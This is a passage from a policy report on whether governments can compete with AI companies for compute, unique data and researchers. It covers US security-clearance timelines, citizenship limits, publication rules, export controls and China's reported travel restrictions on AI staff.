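| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | Expected by July 2026 | 1,100,000 |

The company figures are estimates from Epoch AI. The gap in electricity use is similar. El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) puts the largest company site, which Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, at about 1,037 megawatts in November 2026. That is 35 times El Capitan's draw and more than the city of San Diego uses on average. Epoch AI's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so the real ratio is probably between 25 and 48.

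Argonne's new machines would narrow the gap only for a while, because the record for the largest company site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Equinox will have 10,000 Blackwell chips and Solstice 100,000, according to ALCF's *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*. In May 2026, gentic.news reported that technicians were installing Equinox. Solstice is less certain, and Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who has worked in both government and industry, finds it unclear who is paying for it, where it will stand and exactly what research it is for.

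Epoch AI's *Trends in AI Supercomputers* reports that companies' share of AI computing power rose from about 40 per cent in 2019 to 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell below 20 per cent. The exact shares are uncertain because the data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity. Epoch AI also found that the total computing power of public machines grew 1.8-fold a year and that of private ones 2.7-fold. If both continued to grow at those rates, a public share of 20 per cent in 2025 would fall to about 10 per cent by 2027.

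Europe plans to build up to seven "gigafactories", each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, which would make each about four times as powerful as the EU's largest data centres today (Stan, 2026, *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'*). Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train next-generation AI technologies* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target opening date. If all seven opened with chips as fast as Blackwells, together they would equal about 1.75 million H100s. Epoch AI expects one Meta site, Hyperion, to have twice that by the start of 2028. Newer chips would improve Europe's position. But private investors are supposed to provide €20 billion of the €30 billion cost, and they will presumably want much of the computing for paying customers.

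### What 100 million GPU-hours can do

The governments behind EFAI, the new European laboratory, plan to give it 100 million GPU-hours a year. One GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour. A year has 8,760 hours, so the allocation equals

100,000,000 ÷ 8,760 ≈ 11,400 GPUs

running day and night. A site with the power of a million H100s could do the same work in 100 hours, or just over four days, if EFAI's chips were H100s. If they were Blackwells, it would need about ten days.

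This is still a lot of computing for a research laboratory. OpenEuroLLM (2025), a publicly funded project to build European language models, received just over 10 million GPU-hours on four supercomputers. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second at the precision normally used for training, and a well-run project might achieve 40 per cent of that. At this rate, 100 million hours would provide about 1.4 × 10²⁶ calculations. OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, probably took about 2 × 10²⁵, so EFAI could train roughly seven models of that size each year if it did nothing else, though it doesn't open until 2027.

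For someone choosing a job, the computing available per researcher may matter more than the total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that in December 2025 OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 1.74 million H100s, Google DeepMind 1.58 million and Anthropic 1.19 million. With Meta's and SpaceXAI's AI laboratories, the total was about 6.1 million. OpenAI used about half of its computing for research and the rest to serve customers. If the other four did the same, and 3,000 frontier researchers shared the research half, each had the equivalent of about 1,000 H100s.

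EFAI could offer about 140 GPUs each to 80 researchers, or 38 each to 300. It could match the companies' average for only 11 people, assuming its chips are H100s.

A government could do much better by giving a very large machine to a small team. If the United States reserved all of Solstice for one laboratory, 250 researchers could each have as much computing as the average frontier researcher had in late 2025. That would be a serious offer, but it would weaken as developers added computing. OpenAI quadrupled its computing in 2024 and again in 2025. If all five developers did the same in 2026 without adding researchers, Solstice could match the new average for only about 60 people.

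Public computing centres rarely give researchers immediate access, because they have to share their machines fairly among many scientists. According to slides from EU Space (2026), AI projects can apply for time on Europe's public supercomputers every two months, and review takes about a month, so someone who just misses a deadline waits around three months. Another route takes six months. A researcher used to starting an experiment the same afternoon would find even the faster route frustrating.

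Public machines should appeal more to university researchers, many of whom have only a few GPUs to share. Georgetown's 2022 survey suggested that most academics would not leave for industry over computing alone, but some have surely done so since. Keeping academics at universities would do little to shrink today's frontier teams. But it could leave fewer newcomers to replace anyone those teams lose, which would worsen the companies' shortage and push pay up further.

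The European Union seems to expect more from computing power than from recruitment. According to Dataconomy, RAISE, its AI-for-science programme, will receive €600 million to buy scientists computing time at the AI gigafactories. It will spend €75 million on networks to train and attract people.

### Data that only governments hold

Governments have a stronger advantage in data than in computing, because a company with enough money can buy more chips but not the results of secret nuclear tests. The United States carried out more than 1,000 nuclear tests before stopping in 1992. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, a leaflet that argues for federal funding, proposes using the laboratory's weapons-test data to build "frontier-class AI models for defense and research".

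These would probably not be frontier models, meaning the most capable general systems. Measurements of nuclear explosions show how metals behave under extreme pressure, but they would hardly help a model write software or answer a legal question. Los Alamos would more likely take a general model that someone else had built and train it further on its own data. OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to let the three American weapons laboratories use one of its models on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer.

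Much of the test data is Restricted Data, so researchers need a clearance to see it. The government would probably have to keep any model trained on it secret, because models can reproduce parts of their training data. Such work suits containment, although researchers could still use their general skills in training models anywhere.

CERN has the opposite policy and reaches a similar result. On 15 October 2026 it signed a statement of intent with Mistral, a French AI developer, to build a "Large Physics Model". CERN says physicists now use a chain of specialised programs to work out which particles a collision produced. The new model would do several of these jobs at once, look for unexpected signals and help evaluate designs for future detectors.

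CERN has stored about one exabyte (a million terabytes) of data from its main accelerator, the Large Hadron Collider. The text used to train a large language model, perhaps 15 trillion word fragments, takes up about 60 terabytes. CERN has more than 16,000 times as much data, but the number of bytes is a poor guide to how useful the data is to a general model. Most of CERN's data consists of detector readings, from which a model can learn little about anything except particle physics.

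CERN and Mistral plan to train the first model on billions of simulated collisions, not on the unique part of the collection. Physicists know exactly which particles they put into a simulation, so they can correct the model's errors. A company with enough computing could produce its own simulations using software that physicists share, but it would find it much harder to replace CERN's staff, who know where the simulations differ from the real detectors.

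A national health service can link the health records of millions of patients over decades, which is more than any AI company could collect alone. Approved researchers, sometimes including company staff, usually have to analyse the records inside a secure system and for an agreed medical purpose. A public team could use them to build a model that predicts disease, but training a general chatbot on them would be hard to reconcile with those conditions, and patients might well object.

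Experimental facilities may have the most to offer frontier researchers, because they can produce new data on demand. An AI system could propose a material, a robotic laboratory could make and test it, and the system could learn from the result. The Energy Department and the National Science Foundation are investing in such autonomous laboratories, Wilkinson reports. Experiments produce results that aren't on the internet, and learning from them might improve a general model's scientific reasoning. Such experiments could also help EFAI, which plans to study models of the physical world, according to Le Fil IA's *Sept pays européens lancent à Paris l'initiative EFAI* (2026).

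This seems the best argument that a government can offer something companies cannot, but it applies mostly to very expensive equipment. Most companies would not build a large X-ray source or particle accelerator for AI research. But a developer that found data from chemical-mixing robots valuable could soon set up a room of them and produce its own.

### Whether the people move or only the resources

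Public computing and scientific data could draw some researchers out of the race and into science. Many AI researchers trained as physicists, and a few might prefer working on fusion or medicine to building another language model. Someone who joins a national laboratory to design materials is no longer improving a company's training methods. The move would do little to encourage rival developers, as long as the results stay mainly scientific.

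Few people are likely to do this. If one in ten of the 297 Genesis projects hired a single researcher from a frontier developer, that would be about 30 people, or 1 per cent of the assumed market of 3,000. Lockwood argues in *A critique of the call for public AI* (2024) that staffing is the biggest obstacle to a public rival to the AI industry. Lockwood thinks the government will keep losing AI specialists until it offers competitive pay, a clear mission and a workplace that supports its best people. This is one person's opinion, but it draws on experience in both government and industry. Better computers would not meet any of these three conditions.

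Partnerships give companies access to public resources without requiring them to give up any staff. Large teams that applied for Genesis money had to include a private partner. Wilkinson reports that companies outnumbered universities, national laboratories and every other kind of organisation in the first 278 awards. CERN's agreement with Mistral also lets the company's researchers learn from CERN's physicists without either group changing employers. These arrangements resemble the defence contracts that Moretti and colleagues studied, which led companies to do more research of their own.

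Some European programmes help companies more directly. *The OECD.AI Policy Navigator* reports that start-ups and small firms can use public supercomputers free of charge for innovation projects, which replaces what they would have spent on commercial computing. LUMI, a supercomputing centre in Finland, reported that four start-ups won a total of 8 million GPU-hours in 2024, an average of 2 million each. If renting similar chips cost $2 an hour, each start-up would have saved about $4 million, which it could spend on recruiting. In return, the winners had to publish their findings or release their models for non-commercial use, so the programme also spread know-how.

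EuroHPC JU, which runs Europe's public supercomputers, is also helping to choose one project that will use them to train a general frontier model (EuroHPC JU, 2026), so in that case the supercomputers will help create another competitor.

Public machines could still slow companies by using chips that the companies would otherwise have bought, but the effect looks small. Solstice's 250,000 H100 equivalents are about 4 per cent of what the five leading developers were using in December 2025. If those developers lost that much computing while quadrupling their total every year, they would make it up in about 11 days.

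A government could use its computers and data to draw researchers out of companies by reserving them for its own employees. Anyone who wanted to use the accelerator data or the largest public machine would have to leave their company and join the laboratory. The rule would be easiest to apply to weapons data, which few outsiders can see anyway. For Genesis, it would mean turning away the partners who are supplying $2.4 billion of its tools, and many scientists would lose access to equipment that taxpayers bought for them.

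## Clearances, nationality and the right to publish

A researcher at a public laboratory would need a security clearance before working with weapons data or on a secret training run. In the United States, getting one usually takes more than six months. Perhaps half the researchers a laboratory would want could not get one, because they are not citizens.

### How an American clearance works

The clearance process begins with a conditional job offer, according to the U.S. Intelligence Community's *Security Clearance Process*, so nobody can apply on their own initiative. The candidate reports past addresses, jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts and any drug use on Standard Form 86. Some agencies also require a lie-detector test and a psychological or medical examination. Officials check credit reports and government records, and investigators interview friends, neighbours and colleagues.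 An adjudicator then weighs the findings and decides whether to trust the candidate with secrets.

ClearanceJobs, a recruitment site for people who hold clearances, reports the latest average times for employees of defence contractors.

| Stage | Secret | Top Secret |
|---|---|---|
| Paperwork | 21 days | 20 days |
| Investigation | 59 days | 97 days |
| Decision | 117 days | 126 days |
| Total | 197 days | 243 days |

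Deciding whether to grant a clearance now takes longer than investigating the applicant. At a March meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee in which officials and contractors discuss industrial security, an official explained that investigators had worked through much of their backlog and passed a large number of cases to the adjudicators. Not counting the investigation, a contractor's employee waits 146 days for a Top Secret clearance.

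Clearance times vary by employer. The intelligence agencies quote 9 to 12 months. For Energy Department contractors, the fastest 90 per cent of Top Secret decisions took an average of 187 days in one month of 2025 and 153 in another. These figures are rough, since GAO has found calculation errors in the official statistics and some unmeasured waiting time at the start of the process.

Investigations are getting faster. The average time for the fastest 90 per cent of high-risk cases, which include Top Secret, fell from 157 days to 67 in nine months, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says* that the agency that carries out most investigations is also using AI to make very small decisions, which it then passes to a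 person. The "hours" in the title presumably refer to parts of a check, because whole checks still take months.

About 80 per cent of the workers whom the government vets can start work on a preliminary decision, before the final one, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). For high-risk jobs, the preliminary decision takes about 24 days. But the 80 per cent includes people in ordinary jobs, such as staff at the Agriculture Department, and only about half of agencies supplied figures. One expert told the Institute for Law & AI that some agencies restrict people with interim clearances so heavily that the clearances are of little use.

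A frontier project would also have good reason to be strict about interim access. Someone could learn a training recipe in a week and would still know it if they were refused clearance six months later.

Getting a secure facility approved may take longer than clearing the staff. Contractors told NISPPAC that they wait 12 to 18 months for approval, largely because of a backlog at one organisation.

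### Reasons for refusal

Perry Russell-Hunter, who directs the Pentagon office that hears contractors' appeals, told NISPPAC that 98 per cent of clearance applications and reinvestigations end favourably. At that rate, if a laboratory put forward 500 researchers, ten would not be cleared.

It would probably lose more, because most current applicants expected to pass. Common reasons for refusal include foreign relatives and contacts, debts, drug use and false answers on the form, and AI researchers are unusually likely to have foreign connections. Most American states now allow some marijuana use, but federal law does not. Experts told the Institute for Law & AI that some agencies overlook drug use from several years ago while others tolerate almost none. The institute thinks this could put off candidates from Silicon Valley in particular.

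Applicants from industry have some protection against mistakes. Before the government refuses a clearance, it must issue a statement of reasons, which Russell-Hunter's office checks. In the past year the office reviewed 1,024 of these statements and rejected 90 as factually or legally wrong.

After people pass, computers continuously check official records for arrests, debts and other warning signs about them. ClearanceJobs reports that an unresolved alert can stop someone from moving to a new contract or secret programme, and that employers have no reliable estimate of how long officials will take to resolve it.

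### What a citizens-only rule would do

Only US citizens can hold a clearance. A foreigner with a rare and urgently needed skill can sometimes obtain a Limited Access Authorization, but it covers specified information no higher than Secret and excludes Restricted Data.

No public record shows how many frontier researchers are citizens, so the best evidence is where they took their first degrees. The Economist examined a random sample of 600 papers from the December 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, the largest AI conference. Among authors at American institutions, about 35 per cent had a first degree from China and about as many had one from the United States. The other 30 per cent or so studied elsewhere or had no degree. The two countries' combined share of top researchers at American institutions was 75 per cent in 2022, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023).

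Conference authors are an imperfect guide to the staff of frontier developers, which publish little. The Economist found that 15 per cent of the 483 people credited with work on OpenAI's GPT-5 had a degree from a Chinese institution, but those credited include marketing and design staff. According to a leaked list, half of the researchers at Meta's superintelligence laboratory came from China.

First degrees don't show citizenship either. Some people who studied abroad have since become American citizens, and some who studied in the United States are foreigners. The next table uses the conference shares and the market of 3,000 frontier researchers assumed earlier, and its citizenship rates are guesses.

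| Citizens among people with American first degrees | Citizens among everyone else | Researchers who could apply |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 10% | 1,090 (36%) |
| 90% | 25% | 1,430 (48%) |
| 95% | 40% | 1,780 (59%) |

The rule would therefore exclude between two-fifths and two-thirds of researchers. It would exclude a larger share of newcomers, since people on temporary visas earn 59 per cent of American doctorates in computer science, according to Brookings' *Why China is winning in tech and what the US is overlooking*. Permanent residents, who make up some of the other 41 per cent, can't hold clearances either.

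Employers would bid more for the remaining candidates. With elasticities of 0.5 for supply and 0.1 for demand, the earlier formula implies that pay would rise by 35 per cent if the government hired 300 people from 1,430 citizens, compared with 17 per cent if it hired them from all 3,000 researchers. Companies could replace some of the citizens they lost with foreigners, which would make the rise smaller but spread it to more people.

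The rule would also make it hard to recruit whole teams in the way Los Alamos did. If 48 per cent of researchers are citizens and teams mix at random, only about one five-person team in 40 would be made up entirely of citizens. Real teams are less random, so the true share is probably higher, but most teams would still lose at least one member.

Most of the excluded researchers would presumably stay where they were as long as private developers remained open. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) followed 100 researchers with Chinese first degrees who worked at American institutions in 2019, and found that 87 were still at one in 2025.

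Based on the middle row of the table, a single national project that closed the private developers would leave about 1,570 people without frontier work. Nearly 800 of them would have first degrees from China. If one in ten of those went to work for a Chinese developer, China would gain about 80 experienced frontier researchers because of a policy meant to contain know-how.

The United States is less able to turn researchers away than it used to be. Its share of the world's top AI researchers fell from 46.4 per cent in 2022 to 34.2 per cent in 2025, while China's rose from 27.1 to 40.6 per cent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*.

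### Britain's lighter checks

The AI Security Institute asks much less of its recruits. Everyone must pass a criminal record check and the baseline personnel security standard, which covers identity, employment history and the right to work. The institute strongly prefers people who are eligible for the next level, a counter-terrorist check. Only some posts require a higher clearance. The institute says it may be able to hire people of any nationality.

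The institute's advertisement sets no minimum period of residence, but British vetting usually does. Candidates normally need about three years' residence in Britain for a counter-terrorist check, five for regular access to secret material and ten for the highest level, because investigators need British records to examine. So a researcher arriving from California could start work after the baseline check but might wait years for any higher level of clearance.

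Britain can do this partly because the institute's staff test other people's models and do not usually learn how to train them. A British laboratory that built its own frontier models would probably need stricter checks, and the residence rule would then exclude many of the people the laboratory wanted to attract from abroad.

### Foreigners at American national laboratories

American national laboratories employ many foreigners on unclassified work. Senators who wanted tighter limits said that about 40,000 foreign citizens, including more than 8,000 from China and Russia, had access to the laboratories' sites, information or technology in the 2023 fiscal year. The Energy Department requires a review before a foreigner gets such access, with closer scrutiny for people from countries it considers sensitive. It also bars its employees and contractors from joining talent-recruitment programmes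 run by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

The weapons laboratories are stricter. Since April 2025, a law passed in December 2024 has barred citizens of those four countries from the non-public areas of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia unless the government grants a waiver. A Chinese citizen might be able to do open AI research at Argonne but would be unlikely to get a similar job at Livermore.

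The choice of site would strongly affect a national AI project's security and recruitment. A weapons laboratory already has guards, secure networks and staff who are used to secrecy, while an open laboratory could recruit many more of the researchers now at American companies.

### Publishing and changing jobs afterwards

Since 1985, American policy has left the results of basic research unrestricted unless the government classifies them. A public AI laboratory could let staff publish unclassified work, but anything based on secret methods would need official review first. This requirement would matter most to researchers who accept lower pay in order to publish.

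People with clearances sign a secrecy agreement that binds them for life. Those who see the most sensitive intelligence must also submit relevant writing for review before they publish it. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. The government did not claim that the book contained secrets, but in 1980 the Supreme Court let the government take his earnings from it.

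These agreements do not stop anyone from changing jobs. Conflict-of-interest law limits what former federal employees may do on an employer's behalf, especially in dealings with the government, but a researcher could still leave a public laboratory and join OpenAI days later. OpenAI could not lawfully ask for classified methods, but it could benefit from the researcher's tacit knowledge, which no reviewer would see.

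Congress has gone further for intelligence staff in certain posts, barring them from working for any foreign government for 30 months after they leave and from ever working for the governments of China, Russia and a few other countries. A similar rule for public AI researchers would help keep their expertise from foreign governments, but it would not reduce competition between American companies.

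To do that, the government would have to restrict domestic jobs as well. California, where several of the largest developers are based, refuses to enforce almost all agreements not to join a competitor. Federal law could override this, and paying people during a waiting period would make it fairer. Google DeepMind has reportedly paid some departing staff in Britain not to work for competitors for up to a year. AI changes so quickly that even a temporary ban would make much of what someone knew less valuable, but it would also discourage people from taking the public job.

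### Whether AI know-how could be Restricted Data

The president's rules on classification cover only information that the government owns, controls or produces, or that others produce for it. Officials cannot use them to classify a training method that a company discovered with its own money, but they could if a government employee or contractor discovered the same method at work. This is one of the stronger arguments for public employment as a means of containment, although a government contract would give officials the same power without moving anyone to a new employer.

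Restricted Data is the major exception, because the atomic energy law makes nuclear weapons information secret whoever creates it. Congress could pass a similar law for AI, but nobody knows how far the courts would let such a law go. In 1979 the government obtained an order to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article about how a hydrogen bomb works, which the author had worked out from public sources and interviews. The government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material, so the Supreme Court never decided whether the law is constitutional.

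A similar law for AI would be harder to defend. Information about bomb design has few civilian uses, but the methods used to train a dangerous model also improve translation software and medical research. Courts have treated computer code as speech, and a law covering most advanced AI research would restrict thousands of people who had never worked for the government. Companies could also demand compensation, since the Supreme Court has held that trade secrets can be property. A narrow law, such as one covering methods that help a model design biological weapons, would be easier to defend.

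Export controls may be a more practical tool. Under American law, explaining a controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. The government could require a licence before a company shared certain training methods with a Chinese citizen on its staff. Permanent residents and already published information are exempt. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule to control exports of the weights of the most advanced models, but the Trump administration dropped it that May.

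Such controls would cover private know-how without a takeover or a clearance system. But they would force some foreign researchers off their teams, and would not stop an American from taking a recipe to an American competitor.

### China's reported travel limits

China appears to restrict AI researchers at private companies directly. DeepSeek reportedly collected some employees' passports, and the Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain one as a bargaining chip. Those who went anyway were supposed to report their plans beforehand and brief the authorities afterwards.

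These accounts rely on unnamed sources and do not describe a published law, so it is unclear how many people the limits cover. It is also unclear whether most of the limits are orders or advice that few people would want to ignore.

Travel limits can stop a researcher from taking a job in California, but not from joining another company in Beijing. ByteDance, for example, has lost specialists to Tencent. China may be keeping know-how within its borders while its companies still compete for the people who have it.

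The limits have had no obvious effect on the return of Chinese researchers. Among Chinese NeurIPS authors with foreign graduate degrees, the share who had gone back to China rose from 12 per cent in 2019 to 28 per cent in 2025, according to The Economist. Much of that rise probably came before the limits were widely known, so it does not show that the limits did no harm. Some developers also do not depend on people who have studied abroad, as none of the core contributors to DeepSeek's R1 model had a foreign degree.

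China has found it much harder to recruit foreigners, despite introducing a visa for scientists and offering generous grants. For every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had made the opposite journey, according to The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). Language and politics could explain most of this, but the prospect of having to hand over a passport probably also deters some of them.

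The United States could not easily copy these measures. In 1981 the Supreme Court allowed the government to revoke the passport of Philip Agee, a former CIA officer who was exposing American agents abroad. Revoking the passport of a researcher who wanted a job in Toronto would be much harder to justify.

### Ways to widen the pool

The Institute for Law & AI proposes clearing people before the government needs them. Its most ambitious recommendation is a reserve corps whose members would keep their normal jobs, train together and report for duty in a crisis. A new Top Secret clearance costs the government a little over $5,000, so clearing 500 researchers would cost about $2.5 million, much less than frontier labs would pay them in a month.

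A permanent laboratory could use the same idea by starting the checks a year before it opened. The institute also recommends treating past drug use more consistently. These changes would shorten the wait and reduce refusals, but the institute's study leaves the problem of non-citizens to future research. The reservists would not slow the talent race, because they would stay at their companies until a crisis came.

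Tiered access does more to ease the nationality constraint. A laboratory of 500 people would have to hire 35 per cent of the 1,430 citizens in the middle estimate if everyone needed a clearance, but only 3.5 per cent if 50 people did. Those 50 people could work under rules like those the National Security Agency adopted after Edward Snowden leaked its files in 2013. A former official told AI Frontiers that two authorised people there have to approve sensitive actions and that the agency monitors staff for unusual behaviour.

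As with the narrow rules that Sella Nevo described, the model weights would be safer than the training method. The people who choose the data, run the small experiments and study the failures all learn part of that method. If they all had to be in the inner group, there would again be too few citizens to fill it, but if they were left out, the most valuable know-how would circulate among people without clearances.

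A laboratory could also do unclassified AI work at a site that is already secure. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs’ AI Partnerships* notes that the weapons laboratories keep their nuclear secrets on closed networks, but that the research and support systems around them are more exposed. A hacker looking for commercial AI secrets in those systems might also pick up clues about nuclear work, and the government might mistake the theft for preparations to attack its nuclear systems. CSIS recommends strict approval and identity checks for outside users of the laboratories' data, and keeping the most sensitive information inside the laboratories.

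These precautions guard against intruders but not against staff who leave. A foreign researcher who spent two years on unclassified training experiments behind a guarded fence would know much about how the models are trained, and would be free to take that knowledge home. The arrangement suits work that does little harm if it spreads, such as methods for detecting faults in a model. A laboratory could open that research to foreigners and reserve large-scale pre-training for cleared citizens, though some safety researchers would then lack access to the models they most needed to study.
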